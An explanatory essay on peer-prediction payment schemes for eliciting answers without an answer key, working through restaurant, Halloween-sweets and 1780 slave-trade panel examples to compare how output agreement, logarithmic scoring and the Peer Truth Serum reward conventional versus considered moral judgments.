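# Peer prediction on moral questions: conformity and considered judgment

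## How people can be paid for answers nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when the payer cannot check them. The payer bases each person's payment on how their answer compares with other people's answers. Economists and computer scientists have proposed such methods for product ratings, image labels, reviews of grant proposals and forecasts of distant events. The question does not have to be factual, so a payer could also ask whether an act is wrong, a question that has no answer key either. It is then unclear whether the payment rewards the view a person would hold after reflection or the answer that person expects others to give.

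An *agreement payment* is any payment that depends on how a person's answer relates to other people's answers, with no answer key. The simplest kind, *output agreement*, pays two people a fixed sum if they give the same answer. Peer prediction in the strict sense covers agreement payments designed so that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by answering honestly if the others do too.

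### Answers without a key

Someone who buys weather forecasts can wait for the weather and pay by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating the probability she believes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods for payers who cannot check answers this way, and advises against using any of them when the true answer will become known. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty pays best whatever anyone else reports (at least for a forecaster who cares only about the average payout), but when people are paid for agreeing with each other, whether honesty pays best depends on what the others report.

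Answers can be impossible to check for several reasons. Only the patient in a drug trial knows which side effects she felt. Officials who ask experts about two policies never see what the rejected one would have done. A manager who asks staff how likely the firm is to go bankrupt cannot pay those who gave high odds if it does. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) adds the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, and so can always make her own negative rating come true. Moral questions are harder than most of these, because no later event settles them and no single respondent holds the missing fact.

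People often give their opinions without being paid. Miller and colleagues note that buyers on the auction site eBay left feedback on more than half of a large sample of transactions in 1999, though they received no payment for it. But forming an opinion takes effort, and an honest one may offend. On Slashdot, a news site where users earned points for moderating comments, staff noticed ratings that came in faster than anyone could have read the comments. Payment is meant to encourage both effort and honesty.

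### From matching answers to predicting them

Output agreement, which rewards people when their answers match, seems a natural way to pay for answers nobody can check, but it can give people a reason to hide what they know. Lehmann describes an online game from 2004 in which two players see the same picture and score when their labels match. The game produced large numbers of image labels cheaply, but a player who recognises an Iberian lynx, and doubts that her partner will, does better to type "lynx". Lehmann calls such schemes "disguised guessing games", in which the best strategy is to guess what most people will write.

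Miller and colleagues looked for a payment without this defect and published the result, the peer-prediction method, in *Management Science* in 2005. The method is easiest to follow through their numerical example, which is set in a restaurant.

Suppose a restaurant's kitchen is either strong or weak, and nobody ever learns which. The kitchen's quality is the *shared latent state*, the unobserved fact that makes diners' experiences correlate. Each diner has one meal and forms a private impression of it, good or bad, which is her *signal*. In a strong kitchen 85% of meals are good, and in a weak one 45%. The two kinds of kitchen are equally common, so 65% of all meals are good. Everyone knows these figures from the start, and these shared initial beliefs are the *common prior*.

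When a diner has a bad meal, the chance that the kitchen is strong falls, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to about 21%. Her estimate of the chance that the next diner has a good meal falls only to 54%, while a diner whose own meal was good puts it at 71%. Output agreement therefore fails in this ordinary case. The diner with the bad meal still thinks her peer is more likely to have a good one, so if she is paid only for matching, she will write "good".

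Under peer prediction, each diner reports only "good" or "bad", and the payer turns that report into a forecast of what another diner will report. If she reports "bad", he forecasts a 54% chance that the other diner reports a good meal, and if she reports "good", a 71% chance. He then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the other diner's report in place of the truth. A diner who had a bad meal believes the chance is 54%, so reporting "bad" gives the payer the forecast she would have made. Miller and colleagues work through this example with a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. Her expected score is −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she reports "good". The scores are negative, but the payer can add a constant to all of them without changing which report is best.

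A diner's signal helps her predict other diners' signals, because they all depend on the same kitchen. The payment uses this link to make honesty her best reply if the other diners are honest. When this holds for every diner, honest reporting is a *truth-telling equilibrium*. Miller and colleagues prove that such payments exist whenever different signals lead to different expectations about peers, and that this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

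### Equilibria that carry no information

The proof does not rule out other equilibria. Suppose every diner writes "good" regardless of how her meal was. Each then earns the score for a 71% forecast of an event that is now certain, which is more than honest diners earn on average. No diner gains by answering differently, and the payer learns nothing about the kitchen. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone does best by giving an answer that does not depend on their own signal. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that truth-telling typically does not have the highest expected payoff in the original method. They also propose a slight change to the method that, with two possible signals, can in general give truth-telling a higher expected payoff than any other equilibrium.

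That repair still makes the demanding assumption that the payer knows the common prior. If he does not, then according to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), no adjustment of the payments in a large class of methods can make honesty pay strictly more than every equilibrium in which people swap the labels but are otherwise truthful. In such an equilibrium, people write "bad" for good meals and "good" for bad ones, so their answers contain the same information under the wrong labels.

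Which equilibrium people reach depends partly on what each expects the others to do. The *focal answer* is the one people expect others to pick when all of them want to match. For restaurant ratings, it might be the rating in a well-known guide, or the polite four stars that most diners leave out of habit. (Kong and colleagues use "focal" in another sense, for the equilibrium that pays best.) People can settle on a focal answer without conspiring, as long as it is easy to guess.

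Miller and colleagues suggested that a website could estimate the common prior from old ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, argue that this is circular, because the payments are unnecessary if people rated honestly before anyone paid them, and the old ratings can't be used to estimate the prior if they didn't. They propose asking each buyer twice how likely another buyer is to be satisfied, once before the product arrives and once after. If the buyer's estimate rises, the payer infers that the buyer had a good experience. The payer therefore has to ask before the experience, which is possible while a buyer waits for a camera to arrive but usually isn't for a moral question, because people already have an opinion before the payer first asks.

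How well these methods work on real people is uncertain. Lehmann judges the evidence "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business, mainly because respondents who cannot follow how their reports turn into money have no reason to respond to the incentive. Miller and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They wrote that few raters would check the mathematics, and that an honest rater who lost money through bad luck might blame her honesty.

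### Considered judgments and conventional answers

What the payer wants to know is less clear for a moral question than for a restaurant. The usual starting point is the American philosopher John Rawls, who in his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* wanted moral verdicts reliable enough to test moral principles against. The verdicts had to come from people he called competent judges, who are normally intelligent, informed, open to reasons on both sides, and able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A competent judge's verdict counts as a *considered judgment* only if she will not suffer for it and does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way. She must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. She must also feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges, at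 other times, must have decided similar cases the same way. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, and also verdicts that someone reaches by consciously applying a principle, since using those to test the principle would be circular.

By 1971 Rawls had loosened his definition of considered judgments to those people make when the common excuses for error do not apply. This rules out judgments made with hesitation, in fear, or with something to gain. He added that someone who weighs rival conceptions of justice may still revise her considered judgments to fit one of them, or may keep them as they were. He called the state she reaches reflective equilibrium, and he left open whether everyone's reflection would lead to the same one.

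For questions about payment, a *considered judgment* can be defined simply as the moral verdict a person holds after informed, unhurried reflection. The *conventional answer* is the verdict a person believes their society generally gives. It is a belief about other people, and someone can hold it without having thought about the moral question. On many questions the two coincide, so a payer who gets one also gets the other. They differ most sharply when there is a *vindicated minority view*, a moral view that few people hold now but most would hold after reflection. If reflection leads people to different conclusions, as Rawls allowed, some minority views will remain minority views however long everyone thinks.

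One of Rawls's conditions gives some support to paying people for agreement, and another counts against it. The first is that judges of similar cases agree. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a verdict that competent people dispute, so agreement among them is some evidence for their verdict. The second is that judges have nothing to gain from their verdicts, and people paid for agreeing don't meet it. Designers of peer prediction reply that under their rules, people gain most by reporting honestly. The reply holds as long as people are in the truth-telling equilibrium.

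Even then, the payments may not isolate a respondent's own view, a problem Miller and colleagues identified using an economic model of "yes-men". A subordinate forms one impression of a business plan and another of how the boss will like it. They concluded that no scoring formula can induce reports from which the payer could recover the first impression alone, because the second also helps predict what the boss will say. The subordinate therefore reports, at least in part, what the boss will think. Miller and colleagues proposed asking about each dimension separately (food, decor and service, say) until nothing else a rater privately knows helps predict the next rater's report. On a moral question nearly every respondent is in the subordinate's position, since she has her own view and also a good idea of what people around her say.

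Paying for moral answers is difficult because the conventional answer is easy to learn, while reflection takes time and may lead to an unwelcome conclusion. If two people are paid for agreeing, and each knows the other can also give the conventional answer, they may both give it and leave their considered judgments unreported, or never form them.

### A London panel in 1780

In an example with invented numbers, a payer in London asks a panel in 1780 whether the British slave trade is wrong, twenty-seven years before Parliament abolished it. There are two equally likely states of the world. In one, the case against the trade is strong, and 40% of the panel privately judge the trade wrong. In the other, the case is weak, and 20% do. Each member's signal is her private verdict, "wrong" or "permissible". Everyone knows these figures, but nobody observes which state is the actual one.

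Before looking at her own verdict, a member expects 30% of the panel to judge the trade wrong, the average of 40% and 20%. Suppose she does judge it wrong. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the case is strong:

(0.5 × 0.4) / 0.3 = 2/3

The chance that a randomly chosen peer also judges the trade wrong is then

(2/3 × 0.4) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 1/3

A member who judges the trade permissible reasons the same way. Her verdict had a 70% chance beforehand, so for her the chance that the case is strong is (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7, and the chance that a peer judges the trade wrong is

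(3/7 × 0.4) + (4/7 × 0.2) = 2/7

If peers report honestly, the dissenter expects one in three of them to say "wrong", and the member who accepts the trade expects two in seven to say so, a difference of less than five percentage points. Both think a peer will probably say "permissible", and this is true in either state. What each should report depends on the payment rule.

On an honest panel of a hundred, about forty members would say "wrong" if the case is strong and about twenty if it is weak. The majority answer is "permissible" both times, but the payer can tell from the size of the minority whether the case is strong or weak. If the dissenters report the conventional answer instead, the payer counts a hundred votes for "permissible" either way and cannot tell which is true.

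The example makes two assumptions that favour the payer. The first is that everyone in the room shares a prior that no Londoner of 1780 could have had. The second is that the state is the strength of the moral case. The arithmetic would be the same if the state were how freely people in London were criticising the trade that year, because applying Bayes' rule here requires only a state that makes the verdicts correlated.

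## One moral question under three payment rules

The payer in London has asked his panel whether the slave trade is wrong, and now has to choose how to pay for the answers. The simplest rule is output agreement, which pays members when their answers match. He could instead score each answer as a forecast of another member's answer, as in peer prediction, or pay for matching answers but pay more when the matched answer is unpopular. The panel's beliefs are the same under all three rules. A member who judges the trade wrong (a "dissenter") expects 1/3 of her peers to agree with her, and a member who accepts it expects 2/7 of her peers to judge it wrong.

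### Paying for a match

Suppose the payer gives a member one pound if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer, and nothing otherwise. If the other members answer honestly, a dissenter expects a third of a pound for saying "wrong" and two thirds for saying "permissible", so denying her own verdict doubles her expected pay. A member who accepts the trade expects 5/7 of a pound for saying so and has no reason to say anything else. Everyone therefore says "permissible", and the payer learns nothing from the answers.

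Output agreement draws honest answers from people who think their own answer is the most likely one among their peers. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call this belief self-dominating. It is reasonable when several people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but a dissenter who knows she is in the minority cannot hold it. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion (the false-consensus effect), and Lehmann notes that a dissenter who wrongly thought she was in the majority would answer honestly. On the London panel, then, the only dissenters to answer honestly under output agreement would be those who misjudge how many peers agree with them.

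Raising the sum would not help. In *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, Frongillo and Witkowski study all the rules under which the payer asks people only for their answer. They show that with two possible answers, every such rule that ever rewards honesty has a cut-off. A member does best to say "wrong" if she thinks the chance of a peer saying "wrong" is above the cut-off, and "permissible" if it is below. Under output agreement the cut-off is 50%, however large the sum. Dissenters on the London panel put the chance at 33.3% and the other members put it at 28.6%, so everyone answers honestly only if the cut-off lies between those two figures.

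### Scoring the answer as a forecast

Under peer prediction the payer treats "wrong" as a forecast that a peer will say "wrong" with probability 1/3, and "permissible" as a forecast of 2/7. The logarithmic rule from the restaurant example then gives four possible payments:

- she says "wrong" and her peer says "wrong": ln(1/3) = −1.0986
- she says "wrong" and her peer says "permissible": ln(2/3) = −0.4055
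- she says "permissible" and her peer says "wrong": ln(2/7) = −1.2528
- she says "permissible" and her peer says "permissible": ln(5/7) = −0.3365

A dissenter weights these by her own beliefs, 1/3 and 2/3. If she is honest she expects

(1/3 × −1.0986) + (2/3 × −0.4055) = −0.637

and if she denies her verdict she expects

(1/3 × −1.2528) + (2/3 × −0.3365) = −0.642

Honest reporting scores higher by about 0.005. A member who accepts the trade also scores slightly higher by saying so, at −0.598 against −0.604. The cut-off for this rule is 30.9%, which falls inside the narrow range required for honest reporting to score higher.

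The margin is small because the two verdicts lead to nearly the same forecast, and this is not special to moral questions or to logarithms. Kong and colleagues work through a restaurant example with a different scoring rule, in which a satisfied customer expects 0.530 for an honest report and 0.524 for a false one. The payer could multiply all the payments by a hundred, but he would then also multiply what members gain by all giving the same answer. If everyone says "permissible", each member receives −0.336, while an honest panel averages −0.610. No one gains by breaking ranks, since a lone "wrong" would earn −0.405. Unanimity is therefore an equilibrium, and moving to it from honesty gains a member about fifty times as much as the dissenter gains by being honest among honest peers. (Unanimous "wrong" is an equilibrium too, but it pays −1.099, worse than honesty.)

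Honesty is also fragile when nobody plans to collude. A dissenter thinks a third of her peers share her verdict, but her pay depends on how many report it. If she suspects that more than about 7% of her fellow dissenters will give the conventional answer, her estimate of the share of peers who will answer "wrong" drops below the 30.9% cut-off, and she does better to say "permissible" too. Other dissenters can reason the same way about her.

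### Paying more for rarer answers

Faltings and colleagues propose the Peer Truth Serum, which is output agreement with one change. The payer publishes a running tally of the answers so far, and when two answers match, he divides the payment by that answer's share of the tally. Suppose the tally is 30% "wrong" and 70% "permissible", and every member expected that split before looking at her own verdict. A match on "wrong" then pays 1/0.3 = 3.33 and a match on "permissible" pays 1/0.7 = 1.43.

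A dissenter who honestly reports "wrong" expects (1/3)/0.3 = 1.11. If she reports "permissible" instead, she expects (2/3)/0.7 = 0.95. The member who accepts the trade expects 1.02 for honesty and 0.95 otherwise. A dissenter still thinks "permissible" is the more common verdict, but her own verdict has raised her estimate for "wrong" above its published share and lowered her estimate for "permissible". Faltings and colleagues call beliefs self-predicting when the answer a person holds is the one whose estimated share has risen by the largest proportion. With two answers, this requires only that people who hold a verdict think it more common than people who reject it do.

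The table shows what each rule pays. The first three rows assume that everyone else is honest. Payments can be compared only within a column.

| | Output agreement | Logarithmic peer prediction | Peer Truth Serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter says "wrong" | 0.33 | −0.637 | 1.11 |
| Dissenter says "permissible" | 0.67 | −0.642 | 0.95 |
| Member says "permissible" without considering the question | 0.70 | −0.611 | 1.00 |
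| Average member, if all are honest | 0.60 | −0.610 | 1.05 |
| Everyone says "permissible" | 1.00 | −0.336 | 1.43 |
| Everyone says "wrong" | 1.00 | −1.099 | 3.33 |

Unlike output agreement, peer prediction and the Peer Truth Serum make honesty an equilibrium, but under both rules another equilibrium pays more. Under the Peer Truth Serum, panelists earn the most if everyone says "wrong". This is the vindicated minority view, but it pays well because people expected the answer to be rare, not because of its merits. A panel could earn as much by agreeing on any unpopular opinion, including a cruel one. As the identical "wrong" answers entered the tally, the extra payment for them would shrink towards nothing.

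The third row shows what someone earns without considered judgment. A person who has never thought about the slave trade, and says "permissible" because most people do, earns almost as much under the logarithmic rule as a member who forms a verdict and reports it. Under the Peer Truth Serum she loses about 0.05, where one match can pay 3.33. Under output agreement she earns more than the average honest member. To get people to read about the trade before answering, a payer would have to scale up the payments until these small differences made up for the effort of reading, which would also scale up the rewards for unanimity.

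The payer also has to know the panel's beliefs quite precisely. The cut-off under the Peer Truth Serum equals the published share, so everyone does best by reporting honestly only if the tally shows between 28.6% and 33.3% for "wrong". If it showed 35%, dissenters would do better to deny their verdict. Faltings and colleagues argue that such misreports can be "helpful" when people keep arriving to report, because they pull the tally back towards what people believe, and honest reporting can resume once the tally is close. This is plausible for air pollution, which many people measure over months. But a payer who asks a panel one moral question on one day has no later reports to correct the tally.

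Members must also hold nearly the same beliefs about how common each verdict is. Suppose a member accepts the trade but spends her time among its critics, and so expects 40% of the panel to say "wrong". That is above the cut-off under both peer prediction and the Peer Truth Serum, so she earns more by saying "wrong", even though she doesn't believe it. A member of a shipowning family who thinks the trade is wrong, but expects only 20% of the panel to agree with her, earns more by saying "permissible". The answer that earns a member more depends on her estimate of how common a verdict is, so the payer can infer her own verdict from her answer only if everyone starts from the same estimate. Frongillo and Witkowski note that every rule that asks people only for an answer needs some restriction of this kind on their beliefs. The restriction is hard to satisfy on moral questions, because people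 often choose friends who agree with them.

### What the hidden state could be

In this arithmetic, the strength of the moral case is a hidden fact, like the quality of the restaurant's kitchen. Philosophers disagree about whether any such fact exists. A moral realist holds that the slave trade was wrong whatever anyone thought of it. For her, the hidden state is the moral truth, or how strongly the reasons support it, and a verdict is a fallible impression of that state, like the impression a meal gives of the kitchen. But the kitchen could have been better or worse than it is, while most realists think that if the trade was wrong, it could not have been permissible with everything else about it the same. The 50% prior therefore cannot be an ordinary chance. It has to describe people's uncertainty, like that of someone who has not yet worked out whether 91 is prime.

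A relativist thinks that acts are right or wrong only by the standards of some society, so for her the state is what London's standards implied. If those standards were the verdicts most Londoners gave, the dissenters were mistaken by definition, and their view could become correct only once the majority adopted it. But Londoners may have accepted principles they had not yet applied to the trade, in which case a minority could have been the first to see what those principles required.

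On a third view, expressivism, "the trade is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing anything. The state can then only be a fact about people, such as how widespread the disapproval is. The payments work just as well on this view, since someone's own disapproval is evidence of how others feel. But a payer who finds forty dissenters instead of twenty learns only that disapproval is more common.

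Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, argues that answers to moral questions are informative only about shared standards. He is discussing a method related to the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that pays for answers more common than people predicted, but his argument applies to any survey. His premise is that answers are evidence for a claim only if more people believe it when it is true than when it is false. If Australia's parliament secretly moved the capital to Melbourne, the same few confused people would still name Melbourne, so their answers would not be evidence that it was the capital.

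Armstrong then asks whether Picasso is superior to Van Gogh. If everyone accepts that this is purely a matter of taste, nobody has any information about it. If people widely agreed that bluer paintings were better, their answers would become informative, but they would really be answering which painter used more blue. Similarly, he thinks the question of whether killing is wrong becomes, in practice, whether it is wrong "according to widely shared moral criteria".

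On the London panel, this would favour some dissenters over others. One may have talked to sailors and learned how many captives died on the crossing. Most Londoners would count those deaths against the trade if they knew of them, so her verdict is informative by their own criteria. Another may know no more than her neighbours but think that an African's suffering matters as much as a Londoner's. If her neighbours reject that, then on Armstrong's account her answer is not evidence about the question the panel is really answering. Yet most people might come to hold her view after reflection.

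Part of Armstrong's argument is stronger than the payments require. Even on a matter of pure taste, a person who prefers Picasso has some reason to think that others do too, so a payer could still reward honest reports of preference. Those reports would not, however, give the payer evidence about which painter is better.

Realists can reply that Armstrong's condition does not fit truths that could not have been otherwise. There is no possible situation in which 91 is prime, so it makes no sense to ask whether more people would believe it there. Yet the answers of people who have tried dividing 91 by small numbers are good evidence, because across many numbers their method leads people to say "prime" more often when the number is prime. Realists can likewise argue that, across many moral questions, people who learn the facts and consider everyone affected will call an act wrong more often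 when it is wrong. Shared moral criteria would then be how people find out the truth, as shared eyesight is how they find out whether it is raining.

The reply is coherent, and it answers the claim that moral verdicts could inform us only about shared criteria. But it is hard to show that reflection is reliable. Anyone can check that 91 is not prime by multiplying 7 by 13, but nobody has an independent list of correct moral verdicts against which to check reflection. Some realists point to moral convergence instead. A dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex discusses the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that people have moved for centuries towards one coherent ethical outlook, perhaps because that outlook is objectively true. One speaker objects that people in a dozen civilisations have also converged on wearing ties. Imitation and conquest can produce agreement on a view whether or not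 it is true, so convergence is some evidence for realism but not strong evidence. The reply also covers only verdicts that people reach by reflecting, so it gives the payer no reason to trust an answer that someone repeats out of habit.

### When a verdict is no clue to other people's

Whatever the hidden state is, the payment rules depend on a member being able to infer something about her peers from her own verdict. This condition, called *stochastic relevance*, requires that different signals lead to different expectations about other people's signals. The London panel only narrowly meets it.

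Suppose instead that 30% of the panel judge the trade wrong whether the case against it is strong or weak. A dissenter can then infer nothing from her own verdict about the strength of the case or about other members' verdicts, and every member expects 30% to judge the trade wrong. Under output agreement, members still earn more by saying "permissible". Under the logarithmic rule, both answers become the same forecast and pay −0.611 in expectation. Under the Peer Truth Serum, both pay 1 in expectation. The dissenter neither gains nor loses by answering honestly under these last two rules, so even slight embarrassment about saying "wrong" is enough to change her answer.

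Zhang and Chen (2014) prove in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that no payment rule can fix this. Suppose a person would have the same beliefs about everyone else whichever of two verdicts she held. Her payment depends on her report and other people's reports, but not on her verdict itself, which the payer cannot see. Each possible report therefore has the same expected payment under either verdict. If "wrong" is her best report when she judges the trade wrong, it is also a best report when she judges it permissible, so honesty cannot be her only best reply under both verdicts.

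Zhang and Chen's version of the condition is slightly weaker than the original method's. It requires only that a person's signal tell her something about all the others taken together, not about each of them separately. Zhang and Chen show that whenever their condition holds, a payer who knows the common prior can design payments that make honesty strictly the best reply when everyone else is honest. For a payer who does not know the prior, they propose another method that requires only slightly more of the signals but still assumes that respondents share a prior.

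Stochastic relevance can fail in ordinary ways on moral questions, although Miller and colleagues' view that it would fail only by numerical coincidence is reasonable for a restaurant whose quality is unknown. A member may attribute her verdict to something peculiar to herself, such as a religious experience, and see no reason why anyone else should share it. Or she may already know what other people think. If everyone knows from a reliable poll that 30% of Londoners judge the trade wrong, a member's own verdict doesn't help her guess a stranger's. Pollsters have asked about capital punishment for decades, and someone who has seen the results learns little about public opinion from her own verdict. The payments therefore work only if members agree on how likely each level of dissent is but don't know the actual level.

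### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Several researchers have tried to make unanimity less attractive. Kong and colleagues begin by listing the equilibria of peer prediction with two possible answers, and find between seven and nine. One is honesty and two are unanimous. In most of the others, people choose their answers partly at random. In one such equilibrium on the London panel, each dissenter says "wrong" about 93% of the time and "permissible" otherwise, while all other members say "permissible".

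In their remedy, the payer first chooses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which the answers still carry some information. For some priors, the best such rule pays nothing for a mismatch, one unit for a match on one answer, and less for a match on the other. The payer then fines a member whenever all the *other* members give the same answer. Her own answer doesn't affect whether she is fined, so the fine doesn't change which answer is best for her, but everyone is fined when the group is unanimous.

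The fine works only if honest people are rarely unanimous. On a London panel of five, the other four members' honest answers would all match about 28% of the time, so honest members would often pay the fine. On a panel of a hundred, the chance is far below one in a billion. Kong and colleagues calculate that thirty people are enough in one unfavourable case, where the share of people holding the more common view could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With two people, nothing can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

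The method needs a payer who knows the common prior. It also has trouble with moral questions that almost everyone answers the same way. If 99% of people judge an act wrong, 99 honest peers will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the payer could not tell their agreement from collusion. To avoid this problem, the payer would need to know in advance that the question was contested.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proposes the Disagreement Mechanism for a payer who does not know the prior. Each person reports her own signal and a forecast of other people's. The payer rewards individuals for agreeing with each other, but also pays the group as a whole more when its members disagree. People who arrange to give the same answer collect the individual rewards but reduce the group's payment. Honest people with different signals inevitably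 disagree, because their signals lead them to different forecasts.

Honesty then pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except those in which people swap the labels, which pay the same. When people follow different strategies, the guarantee is weaker and holds only approximately in large groups. The paper calls label-swapping unnatural and risky, and it does seem unlikely on a moral question. A more realistic worry is that members might coordinate on something easy to notice, such as which church they attend. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the verdict is the only thing each person privately knows.

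### Trick or treat

These proofs compare how much different equilibria pay, but people may not choose the one that pays best. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how people behave, in what the researchers describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction method. They recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 1,988 of them played 861 games in the main experiment. Each worker could take part only once and had to pass a quiz on the rules.

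The researchers presented the game as a Halloween story. Some children visit a house that is equally likely to be of type A or type B. In type A, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, while in type B 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown who cannot see it pays the child according to what all the children claim to have received. The sweet is the signal and the house is the hidden state. Workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each worker received a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, from $0.10 to $1.50.

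In one version, players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. At the start, 8% of the groups were all claiming M&M's regardless of their sweets, and by the end about 46% were. Only 5% of the groups ended up honest. About a third of the players claimed M&M's from the first round to the last, and another third switched to doing so later.

The researchers then made the two unanimous equilibria pay the same, with $1.50 for any match and $0.10 for any mismatch. This is output agreement with a small payment for mismatches. It should have supported honesty better than it did on the London panel, because with these proportions each player thinks her peer most likely holds the same sweet she does, which makes honesty an equilibrium. At the start, 32% of the players reported honestly, twice the share in the previous version. Even so, 36% of the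 groups settled on always claiming gummy bears, and fewer than 4% ended honest. The payments did not favour gummy bears over M&M's, but gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of the sweets, and players wrote in the exit survey that they had used this to coordinate.

Gao and colleagues also tried two rules that discouraged unanimity, in groups of four. Under the first, unanimity was not an equilibrium, since a player could gain by breaking it. Under the second, unanimity paid only $0.15 a round while honesty paid $0.50. Both rules stopped most groups from becoming unanimous, but no group under either rule settled on honesty. At most a fifth of the players reported honestly throughout, and more than half of those under the first rule chose almost at random, possibly because they could not work out what to do. This counts against the hope that players will report honestly once a rule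 discourages unanimity, although Gao and colleagues did not test the schemes of Kong and colleagues.

In a final version, workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategy. However, the workers on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so pay may not explain all of the difference from the other versions. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from her claims, and a simpler method of classifying the games gave almost the same results.

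The experiment may make peer prediction look worse than it would be in use. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, whereas payers use these methods largely because honest work takes effort. The groups also stayed together for many rounds, which gave players time to find a common answer. Gao and colleagues suggest mixing the players again each round. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have reason to do.

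The instructions told players they were free to claim either sweet, and many people would feel worse misreporting a moral conviction than misreporting a sweet. That might keep more dissenters honest, at least when the sums are small. The result with equal payments is less encouraging for a minority view, because players with no other reason to prefer one answer chose the more common one. Members of a London panel would answer only once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds, but most would already know which answer was conventional.

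## Paying people to match others' ratings of right and wrong conduct

Some economists pay people to give the conventional answer because they want to study *social norms*, the views about how people should behave that members of a group share and know they share. Their most popular method comes from *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013). People read about a choice that someone else faces, rate how socially appropriate each option is, and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This is output agreement, except that people try to match a whole group instead of a single partner. Several researchers have since compared these paid answers with the ones people give when simply asked for their own view.

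### Rating a stranger's choice

The choices come from the *dictator game*, an experiment in which one person receives money and decides how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people at three American universities to judge such a decision without making it. One group read that Individual A had $10, that Individual B had nothing, and that A could give B any whole number of dollars. They rated all eleven options on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The instructions described appropriate conduct as consistent with moral or proper social behaviour. At the end, the experimenter drew one option at random. Everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session earned $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan, on top of $7 for turning up.

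Krupka and Weber left a midpoint off the scale because they worried that people trying to match others' ratings would choose "neutral" simply because it stood out, whatever they knew about norms.

A second group read about a "bully" version, in which A and B each start with $5 and A can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven divisions of the money and differ only in the act that produces them. The table gives the average ratings for five of the divisions, where −1 means that everyone chose "very inappropriate" and +1 that everyone chose "very appropriate".

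| Final division (A, B) | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | give nothing | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | leave things alone | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | give $10 | 0.18 | give $5 | 0.04 |

Both groups rated the equal split most appropriate and keeping everything least appropriate. But taking got worse ratings than giving too little, even when B ended up with the same amount. The most common rating for leaving B with $4 was "somewhat appropriate" when A had given the money and "somewhat inappropriate" when A had taken a dollar. Each person rated only one version, so the difference did not come from raters comparing the two.

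Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play one version or the other with real dollar bills. Leaving out the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% did so in the bully version. The ratings had predicted the difference, because in the bully version even a small departure from equality counts as taking. To measure how much the norm mattered, Krupka and Weber assumed that people weigh money against appropriateness, and estimated the weights from the students' choices:

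value of an option = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × average rating

Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raises the rating by 2, which is worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656 = $5.66. With these weights, keeping all $10 scores higher than an equal split in the standard version (5.07 against 4.90) but lower in the bully version (4.89 against 5.01).

The method also helped explain puzzling results from other laboratories. In one experiment, dictators could leave quietly with $10, and the other person never learned that there had been anything to share. Real dictators who had this option shared about half as much on average as those who did not. Krupka and Weber's raters gave the quiet exit −0.07, against −0.80 for playing the standard game and keeping everything, although the other person gets nothing in either case. The amount of money dictators would give up to respect the norm did vary with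 the stakes, and was only about $2.67 in a $5 game.

### Conventional answers as the goal

Krupka and Weber's payment gave raters a reason "not to reveal their own personal preferences". Suppose a rater thinks it is acceptable for a dictator to keep the money, but ticks "very inappropriate" because she expects others to. She has not misled the researchers, because they want to know what her society approves of, and she has told them. Output agreement hid the dissenters' verdicts on the London panel, but Krupka and Weber were not asking for raters' own verdicts.

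The London payer could use the method for a question of this kind, such as whether a merchant who invested in a slave ship would feel ashamed in front of his neighbours. He would be mistaken only if he took the panel's ratings as its members' own judgment of the slave trade.

The rule penalizes dissent more than paying people to match a single partner does. On a London panel of a hundred people answering honestly, a dissenter who says "wrong" would match the most common answer only 1 or 2 percent of the time, but would match a single peer one time in three.

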